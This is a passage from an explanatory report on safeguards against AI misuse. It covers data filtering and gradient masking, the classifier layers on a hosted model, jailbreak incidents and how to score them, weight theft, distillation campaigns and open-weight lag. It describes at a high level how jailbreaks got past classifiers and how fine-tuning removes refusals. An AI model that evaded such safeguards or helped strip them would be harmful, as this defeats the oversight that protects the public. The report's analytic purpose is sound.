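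|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment articles too | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The original training data contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology, so undoing the masking took about two-thirds as much text as teaching the subject originally. Masking was no more durable than the strict filter, but the model kept more of its knowledge of chemistry and medicine. These models are tiny by current standards, and Shilov and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept.

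A maker that uses masking also gets two models from one training run, because it can keep a copy with the reserved weights intact. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended this with a method called GRAM, giving a model with 800 million weights separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. One training run produced versions that closely matched five separately filtered models, using a fifth of the computation. A maker could publish the version with no modules and reserve the others for users with a legitimate need.

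GRAM's advantage over filtering was largest when half of the training text had no labels. In that case, the GRAM model did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model trained with 60% as much computing power, while the filtered model did as well as one trained with 85%. The GRAM model still had substantial ability in those subjects, so good labels still matter. Anthropic, which supported the work, has not used GRAM in any Claude model or tested it on a model as large as the leading ones.

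### Does it work better in larger models?

In several studies, filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Roland and colleagues trained models with between 50 million and 5 billion weights, and found that the performance gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects widened with model size. They suggest that a small model improves at virology mostly by getting better at English, which it can learn from any text. A larger model has already mastered English, so further improvement depends on texts about virology.

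A larger gap does not have to mean a more durable safeguard. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how much medical text it took to bring filtered models level with unfiltered ones, and for filtering alone the amount did not rise with size. They then added active suppression. Ordinary training changes the weights θ in the direction that reduces the model's prediction error L. After every 50 steps of it, Glarou and Jaggi took one step the other way on medical text that the filter had removed. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

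ordinary: θ ← θ − η × ∇L(θ)

suppression: θ ← θ + c × η × ∇L_medical(θ)

where ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest, η sets the size of a step, and c makes the suppression steps three to five times larger. The table gives the medical text needed to undo each safeguard, in millions of tokens.

| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
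|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression made the safeguard 20 times as hard to undo, with almost no loss of general ability and some loss in biology. But undoing it still took only two million tokens, which is a very small amount of text. These figures are far below those of Shilov and colleagues, probably in part because Glarou and Jaggi tested how well a model predicts medical research articles, and fine-tuning on such articles also teaches their style. Durability measured in tokens is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test defined recovery.

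Evidence from a much larger model is less encouraging. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for its open-weight gpt-oss-120b and cut several other biology data sets by about half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared it with OpenAI's o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not cut in this way. Once trained to stop refusing, the two models did about equally well on biology tests. This shows that halving the data achieved little, unsurprisingly, since a model can learn a good deal from the other half. It is weaker evidence about thorough removal, and the two models may have differed in other ways.

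Companies could settle the matter with their own leading models, but they publish few details. O'Brien and colleagues found that several mentioned filtering but none explained precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the result. Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training data.

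### Biological models

Filtering is also the usual safeguard for biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. As *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) notes, the developers of the genome model Evo 2 left out the sequences of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins.

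Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, trained protein models with and without viral data. Leaving out the viral data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and hardly affected their performance on other tasks. But they found that the exclusion was not very robust to further training. They conclude that governments or developers may also need to control access to the models or to the most sensitive data.

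### Looking it up and working it out

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models an abstract containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well. When they added circuit breaking to a filtered model, the model failed to use the abstracts. However, no combination of defences withstood an adversary who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

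AI agents can search the web. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work, warns that search tools limit what any measure taken during training can guarantee. O'Brien and colleagues argue that where a search can find the information, a person could run the same search, so the model adds little. That is fair for a single fact, but less reassuring for an agent that can find many papers, compare them and draw up a plan, which most people could not do with a search engine.

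Models may also reconstruct some of what a filter removes. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which language models inferred general facts from pieces of information scattered through their training data. It is still unclear whether a dangerous ability could emerge this way from documents that a practical filter would approve. Better reasoning presumably makes this more likely, and would also help a model use what it finds online. Kyle O'Brien has since warned on the forum LessWrong that companies may be treating filtering as a robust solution, and expects that even aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

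### Which harms it suits

Filtering works best on precise knowledge that appears in few documents. O'Brien and colleagues contrast this with propensities, such as a tendency to write insults or to go along with harmful requests. A model needs no specialist facts to write insults, and the necessary words are common throughout its training data. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate, perhaps because the training data contained too little toxic text for the models to learn to recognise it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

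Hacking skill is difficult to leave out for a different reason. Finding flaws is part of reading code well, so a maker can't remove that skill without removing much of what programmers pay for. GRAM's cybersecurity module does not solve this problem. Roland and colleagues trained it on research papers about security, while the rest of the model still learned from ordinary code. They showed that deleting the module made the model worse at predicting the text of such papers, but did not test whether it became worse at finding flaws.

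Knowledge of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons is therefore the strongest candidate for filtering. The most dangerous knowledge is specialised, and few people need it for legitimate work. Vaccine researchers do need it, and a strict filter would make the model less useful to them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a host could let trusted users connect a filtered model to a database of the missing knowledge, since filtered models are good at using information they are given.

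## Safeguards on models the maker hosts

A company that hosts its model can leave dangerous knowledge in the weights and control each use of it, so vaccine researchers and security testers lose less than they would if that knowledge had been filtered out. Anthropic has described in unusual detail the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that, without safeguards, the underlying model turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable model Anthropic had previously offered to the public.

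### One request through the layers

Suppose the hospital hires a tester, who finds the missing length check in its scan viewer. She asks Fable 5 to write a scan file that takes over the program, so that she can show the hospital how serious the flaw is. A criminal could send the same request.

The host can start by looking at the user's account. This may reveal little, since Fable 5 is open to the public. But the host can ask for more evidence of identity at any time, or ask only the people who want riskier kinds of help, as Anthropic does through its Cyber Verification Program for security professionals. The maker of an open-weight model could ask for identification before a download, but not again later, and copies can reach people who never identified themselves.

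Fable 5's classifiers check both requests and answers in two stages. A probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers passing between the model's layers, screens all traffic. It sends anything suspicious to a second language model, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Running a second language model on every message would presumably cost too much. The impossibility proof by Ball and colleagues does not cover the probe, because the probe has access to the model's internals, but this is not evidence that the probe works well.

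A host can replace classifiers without changing the model. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. By the end of the month, Anthropic had a new classifier that blocks the same technique in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The maker of an open-weight model can also publish a better classifier, but can't make anyone use it.

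If the classifiers let the tester's request through, the model itself may still refuse. A host can retrain the model and replace the old version. It can also edit the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. Shortly before launch, Anthropic changed Fable 5's system prompt to discourage the model from advising drug users on doses, and left the retraining for later models. People who run an open-weight model write their own system prompts.

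The classifiers run separately from the model, so a jailbreak that overcomes the model's refusal does not switch them off. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic made this point in reply to a researcher who claimed to have broken Fable 5. The classifiers also keep checking while the model works. In one test the model had up to 300 turns to build an attack on part of the Chrome browser, and the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. So a block may come only after the model has done a fair amount of work. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 then takes over and the user gets a notice. The tester's request counts as developing an attack, which Fable 5 blocks even for honest professionals. She would probably have to use Opus 4.8, which has its own, weaker safeguards.

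Unlike the maker of an open-weight model, the host can also store requests and analyse them later. This may expose someone who collects ransomware in harmless-looking pieces. After examining the researcher's claim, Anthropic reviewed recent use of Fable 5 and said it found no sign that anyone had obtained genuinely dangerous material.

Finally, the host can close a user's account. A determined user may return under another name, so this works best where identity checks are strict. The host can also withdraw the model from everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from 12 June 2026 after a US government order.

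If the layers failed independently, their miss rates would multiply. Three layers that each missed one harmful request in ten would together miss

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in a thousand. Real layers do worse than this against a skilled adversary, who looks for an input that defeats all of them at once.

### The safety margin

A classifier typically gives each exchange a score, and the company picks the score at which blocking starts. Any threshold will produce some mistakes, so the company has to choose between blocking more harmless requests and letting more harmful ones through. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests it considered probably harmless. It calls this range of extra blocking the safety margin, and made it much larger than for any earlier model.

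Anthropic later published the four categories of request that its classifiers try to distinguish. The table shows how the company meant Fable 5 to treat each category.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an attack during an authorised test | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding a flaw that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
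| Benign | Debugging, or studying logs after an attack | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The margin makes it less likely that a harmful request will fall just under the line and get through. It also limits the effect of small jailbreaks. A trick that makes requests look slightly safer may unblock one inside the margin, such as a search for a common flaw, while a request for ransomware stays blocked.

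Anthropic says that the Amazon researchers got no further than this. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same flaws. The researchers had also obtained code that exploited one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could also write such code. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and *Governing Jailbreak Incidents*, which the Washington think tank CNAS published four days before Anthropic's account, describes the severity as contested. The classifier that Anthropic trained in response also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

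### Rare harms and false alarms

When harmful requests are rare, even a very accurate classifier blocks more benign requests than harmful ones. In an invented example, one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of benign ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 harmful ones and 9,999 benign ones.

| | Requests | Blocked | Allowed |
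|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Benign | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The classifier blocks 10,098 requests, of which 99 are harmful. In general, if h is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of benign requests that it wrongly blocks, then the harmful share of all blocked requests is

h × c / (h × c + (1 − h) × f)

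which here comes to just under 1%. A host that closed an account after a single block would be wrong about 99 times in 100, if each request came from a different person. It needs a pattern of requests before it can reasonably suspend anyone, which is one reason to keep logs.

A second classifier can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose it reads only the 10,098 requests that the first one flagged, has the same error rates, and makes its mistakes independently. It would flag about 98 of the harmful requests and only 100 of the benign ones, missing one more harmful request than the first classifier alone. In practice the mistakes will overlap, because two classifiers often flag the same benign requests, so the gain from Fable 5's two stages is probably smaller.

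Widening the margin stops more harmful requests but also blocks more benign ones. Suppose the company returns to a single classifier and sets it to catch all 100 harmful requests, but it now blocks 5% of the benign ones. It would block 49,995 benign requests, about 40,000 more than before, to stop one more harmful request. That might be worthwhile if the harmful request would have shut down a hospital and the honest users only had to accept an answer from a slightly weaker model, but it would not be if the attacker could have found the same help elsewhere.

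Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement, reports that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so this figure is not directly comparable with the example. Most of the people affected were probably honest, since criminals are likely to be a small share of Anthropic's customers.

### One model in two forms

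A host can reduce these mistakes by finding out who its users are. Anthropic released the same model as Fable 5, for general use, and as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software and infrastructure. This required no second training run, because the two forms share the same weights and differ only in the checks around the model. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* proposed a similar arrangement a year earlier.

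Anthropic has since adjusted the boundary between the two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which came out in September, says that anyone may now use the model to look for flaws in source code, the form programmers write. The classifiers still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form computers run. The rule is based on the reasoning that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often do not. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it still blocks the hospital's tester if the hospital bought its scan viewer from a company that keeps the source code secret.

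Anthropic also sells narrower access to Mythos 5.1 through Claude Security, a product that uses the model to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs for a person to review. Any company on Anthropic's enterprise plan can use the product without direct access to the model.

Direct access has widened more slowly. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, which excluded British hospitals. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can now apply for access to the current Mythos model through two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Each organisation admitted makes the programmes more useful, but also adds employees who might misuse their access and passwords that someone might steal.

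### How long the safeguards have lasted

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has spent several years trying to break the safeguards on hosted models, with the makers' cooperation. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. Experts looked for a universal jailbreak for each that would get answers to requests about biological misuse. They needed ten minutes for the first model, using a weakness that was already public, but more than seven hours and a new attack of their own for the second.

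This roughly fortyfold increase is impressive, but it comes from only two models and one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the jailbroken models gave answers about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Protection was much weaker for some models, and often for subjects other than biology. General ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack, and AISI attributes most of the difference to the effort companies put into their defences.

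Attackers have improved too. In early 2026 AISI developed a stronger way of searching for jailbreaks, and in April it found a universal one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). But the same article also cites Anthropic's statement in January that testers had spent over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on one of the company's defensive systems without finding a universal jailbreak.

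AISI and Anthropic made statements about Fable 5 that seem to conflict. AISI reported in June that its testers had developed a jailbreak within a few hours that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. AISI called these results interim and warned against comparing the times with those from its other tests, because it had to adapt its methods to a new setting. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

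Both statements can be true because the two organisations defined "universal" differently. Anthropic's system card uses the word only for a jailbreak that unblocks most or all hacking tasks, and many of its test tasks involve a long series of actions. AISI's earlier report counted any attack that worked across a range of harmful requests, so the June jailbreak for single questions might well have qualified under that definition.

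Anthropic's other evidence is substantial but has gaps. A public competition drew about 100,000 attempts, or perhaps 1,000 hours of work, and produced two jailbreaks, each for one fairly simple task. But the contestants attacked Opus 4.8, with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, and could not use highly automated methods. A private competition on Fable 5 itself received only 2,000 submissions, none successful. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, got the protected Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in Firefox after spending five days adapting an earlier jailbreak to the final safeguards. Anthropic had said it expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, a much more modest claim than many readers probably took from the headline figures.

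Comparisons with earlier models suggest that safeguards have become stronger. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 73% of a set of hacking tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that the security company 0DIN tried jailbreaks it already knew about and found 130 that worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended the model before 0DIN had finished testing.

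There is less evidence on newer versions. In September, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This is weaker than its June assurance, because a jailbreak counts as critical only if it is universal and also easy to find and use. eWeek reports that AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, before its release.

### Scoring a jailbreak

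The security writer Bruce Schneier said of the June events that people had bypassed Fable 5's restriction "within days". *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026) does not distinguish between getting one borderline answer and a complete attack. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale that would make this distinction. The draft scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

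| What the scale measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools do as well | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth: how many kinds of attack it works for | One flaw | Many targets and methods |
| Ease of weaponisation: how much effort an attack still takes | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
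| Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain it | Months of specialist work | Already public |

The sum of the scores gives a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the level is zero whatever the other scores are. The company cannot lower the level, but it can raise it if the sum seems to understate the danger, for example when a narrow jailbreak reveals a grave flaw in widely used software.

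Anthropic illustrates the first measure with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. At that time, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output would score zero. The Amazon jailbreak would presumably score zero too, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same work.

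Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a reasonable way to decide which jailbreak to fix first. But if every company's safeguards are equally bad, each can compare its jailbreaks with what other companies' models will do and report that they give attackers nothing extra, even though attackers benefit from every model.

CNAS suggests a different set of four measures: how many subjects a jailbreak covers, how dangerous the resulting material is, how many people can obtain the jailbreak, and its "depth". Depth means whether it works for a single question, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. Measuring depth would have been useful in June, when AISI had broken the safeguards for single questions but only partly broken them for longer tasks. Anthropic's draft has no separate measure of depth. CNAS would also have government agencies assess severity.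 A company that scores jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in low scores.

### What hosting costs users

To analyse logs, a maker has to keep them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began storing all traffic for 30 days, even for customers whose contracts had ruled out any storage. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that the company needs the data to improve its classifiers and will not train models on it. This assurance may not satisfy a hospital whose requests contain patient records. The research firm Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* raises another worry, that safety monitoring is now close to potential government access. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic was offering business customers new safeguards.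 The company said these protected customers as well as storing nothing would, while still letting it police misuse.

The drawback most users notice is that safeguards interfere with legitimate work. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complains that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sends the user to Opus 4.8. That is better than a refusal, but a biologist who pays for the best model does not always get it. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 interferes with legitimate work less often than Fable 5 did at launch, at least in cybersecurity, though still more often than its cheaper Opus 5.

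Customers also depend on one company's judgement about what they may do. Besides weapons and hacking, Fable 5's classifiers screen for attempts at distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) and some of the engineering work involved in building leading AI models. Anthropic says this is because it does not want to speed up developers who may have weaker safeguards. But its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to build competing models, so the block also protects its business. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each motive counted.

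Within two days of launch, Anthropic changed how this last safeguard worked. Being able to change the rules so quickly is the main advantage of hosting a model over publishing its weights, but customers must accept whatever the company decides. The hospital could keep an open-weight model on its own machines as a reserve. It would probably be less capable than Fable, but nobody could change its rules or withdraw it.

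## How restricted capabilities spread: theft, distillation and catching up

The hospital's backup open-weight model may be weaker than Fable, but its successors will probably match today's Fable before long. A capability can spread beyond the safeguards on one company's servers in three main ways: someone can steal the weights, train another model on the hosted model's answers, or independently build an equally capable model.

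### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model. The American research organisation RAND (2024) points out that the thief then needs only the model's architecture, which is the plan of how its layers fit together, and the hardware to run it. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND estimated that the hardware would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The classifiers stay on the maker's servers, and fine-tuning can remove the refusals.

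RAND listed 38 ways to get at the weights, including bribery, password theft and armed break-ins. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND then defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A second proof of identity at login |
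| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights stay on servers, never on employees' own devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in most of their ordinary operations | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights not in production use stay on a completely isolated network |

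The SL4 limit on outgoing data takes advantage of the size of the weights. If a model takes up S bytes and data can leave at no more than r bytes per second, copying the model takes at least

t = S / r

If the model takes up a terabyte (10^12 bytes), a thief copying it at 10 million bytes per second needs about 28 hours. At 100,000 bytes per second, it takes almost 116 days, which gives the company a good chance of noticing. But a service with millions of users has to send out far more than 100,000 bytes of text per second. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with ordinary use, while others thought they would seriously harm legitimate users without stopping thieves.

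In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible for the time being. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* now provides a first version of a detailed standard, but the leading companies are well short of SL5. Security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, according to a Financial Times report of December 2026 that Mehta summarises in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said they were "not even fully" at SL3. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers using advanced techniques. Rosen said better security would require isolating systems and restricting employees' access, which could slow the companies' work on new models.

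Few thefts are publicly known. RAND knew of one leading model that had irreversibly leaked, and arguably a second, but it warned that states' most advanced operations seldom become public. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had obtained access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, an early version of its most capable model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Mythos Preview had been exposed for about two weeks, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Nobody took the weights, so Anthropic could end the access within 90 minutes of finding out, which it could not have done with a stolen copy.

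A government that stole a leading model would have good reason to keep it secret, whereas a disgruntled employee might publish it. Security at about SL3 is therefore weakest against the thieves who are least likely to share what they take, though a government could still use a stolen model to attack others.

Thieves can also take the know-how that goes into a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes it as harder to protect than weights, because it is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and a brief conversation can reveal some of it. A rival with that know-how still has to train a model, but can do so more cheaply.

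### Learning from a model's answers

Distillation means sending a large number of requests to a strong model, called the teacher, and training a weaker one, the student, to give similar answers. It doesn't require a break-in. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

A company that owns the teacher can see the probability q(w) that the teacher gives to every possible next token w. It can train the student's probabilities, p(w), to match by reducing

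−Σ q(w) × log p(w)

which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. An outsider usually sees only the token that the teacher chose, and has to treat its probability as 1 and all the others as 0. This loses information about the alternatives the teacher considered, so an outsider will generally need more answers to learn the same thing.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude without permission, in more than 16 million exchanges.

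| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision and the skills an AI agent needs |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |

DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lead to an answer, so that a student model could learn the steps as well as the result. It also had Claude grade answers, and a developer can use such grades to train a model by trial and error. MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

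The average account made fewer than 700 exchanges, so a single account might look like that of an ordinary busy customer. The companies bought access through resellers that ran networks of false accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with other customers' requests. Anthropic says it identified the campaigns by their repetitive requests, shared payment methods and technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees. It describes this evidence but does not reproduce it, so outsiders have to trust much of its account. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

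Distillation copies only the behaviour that the distiller prompts the model to show. If each of DeepSeek's exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, they would total 300 million tokens, a tiny amount next to the trillions used in the first stage of training a large model. That is far too little to give a model most of its knowledge, though a small amount of good data late in training can noticeably change how well a model uses its knowledge. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, conceded in an April 2026 memorandum about Chinese distillation that the resulting models do not have the full capabilities of the American ones.

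Safeguards are unlikely to carry over to a distilled model. Distillation does not copy the teacher model's classifiers, and a distiller who asks mostly about coding will collect few refusals for the student model to learn from. But the classifiers still limit what the student can learn, because it cannot copy answers that they blocked. Good classifiers should therefore make it hard to distil narrow knowledge about biological weapons. They offer less protection against the spread of hacking skill, much of which comes with learning to code well.

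In February Anthropic described four countermeasures. It had built classifiers to spot distillation, was sharing technical clues with other AI companies and cloud providers, and had tightened checks on the kinds of account distillers most often faked, such as those for schools and start-ups. It was also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. That looks difficult, because a clear explanation of a program helps a student model for much the same reason it helps a programmer.

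The complaints continued despite these measures. In September three American security agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint warning. MeriTalk reports that the agencies accused the companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew about this, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

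### The dispute over Kimi K3

The most prominent accusation concerns Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot unveiled in mid-July 2026. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that the model matched or beat Claude Fable 5 on some tests at a fraction of the cost. Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026) reports that Kratsios alleged within days that Moonshot had targeted Fable 5 with large-scale distillation. The administration also threatened sanctions.

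The Chinese government called the accusations baseless and the threats "technological bullying". *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that AI researchers outside the dispute were also sceptical, citing a lack of evidence, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that much of K3's success came from the talent, infrastructure and resources that went into it.

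The dates partly support the sceptics. Fable 5 came out only in June and was unavailable for more than half of that month, so Moonshot had at most a few weeks to use it. MiniMax's quick switch shows that a company could collect useful answers in that time. Moonshot may well have done so, but it could hardly have built most of K3's ability from them. Answers from earlier Claude models, which Anthropic says Moonshot had been collecting on a large scale, could have contributed more.

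### How far behind are open-weight models?

A hospital worried about ransomware has more reason to care about how soon criminals can download a model as good as today's best than about how a Chinese company improved its model. In July 2026, AISI tried to measure this delay for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave open-weight and hosted models the same tasks, paired each open-weight model with the hosted model that performed most similarly, and counted the months between their releases.

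AISI used two kinds of test. The first had 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst with little security experience could do to ones that need a security professional with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so it was four months behind. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind.

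The second kind of test required a model to carry out, on its own, a long attack on a simulated company network. The main test has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Averaged over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old Claude model that was not among the best at hacking even when it was new. AISI's overall estimate of four to seven months therefore fits the best open-weight model better than it fits V4-Pro.

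In tests of models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a wider gap, of six to ten months.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |

GLM-5.2 was further behind on long attacks than on short tasks, perhaps because one failure in a long attack can stop everything that follows. Neaher compares distillation to schools that teach pupils to pass tests without fully understanding the subject. A model trained that way might also look closer to the leaders on short tasks than in a long attack on an unfamiliar network. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it could not keep a long plan going. AISI has fewer tests of long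 attacks, so it regards those results as weaker evidence.

Such a gap can be calculated only for abilities that open-weight models have already matched. GLM-5.2 caught up with a model from February, but in April Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will repeat those jumps. Catching up could take much longer than four months, or less if rival companies already know roughly what to do.

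The open-weight models were cheap to use and had weak safeguards. One run of the long attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated their capabilities slightly.

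None of these figures separates independent progress from copying. Z.AI, whose GLM-5.2 led the open-weight models in AISI's tests, is among the companies the American agencies accused of distillation. If the accusation is true, better protection against distillation might lengthen the gap, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Cheaper training helps the leaders too

Even without theft or distillation, abilities would spread as training became cheaper. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that more efficient training lets more people reach any given level of ability and also lets the companies that spend most reach a higher level than before.

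Suppose it costs $100 million today to train a model that can break into a typical hospital network, and that this cost halves every eight months. After t months, the cost in millions of dollars is

C(t) = 100 × 2^(−t/8)

Suppose also that the leading company keeps spending $100 million on each new model. The last column shows how much it would have to spend at today's efficiency to get the same result.

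| Months from now | Cost of today's ability | What the leader's $100 million is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 8 | $50 million | $200 million |
| 16 | $25 million | $400 million |
| 24 | $12.5 million | $800 million |
| 32 | $6.25 million | $1.6 billion |

In two years, a company with $12.5 million to spend will be able to train a model as capable as the leader's current one. The leader will still have eight times as much to spend, as it does now. The ability to break into hospital computer systems will therefore spread even though the smaller company has not narrowed the gap in spending.

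Someone with a budget of B million dollars has to wait

8 × log₂(100 / B)

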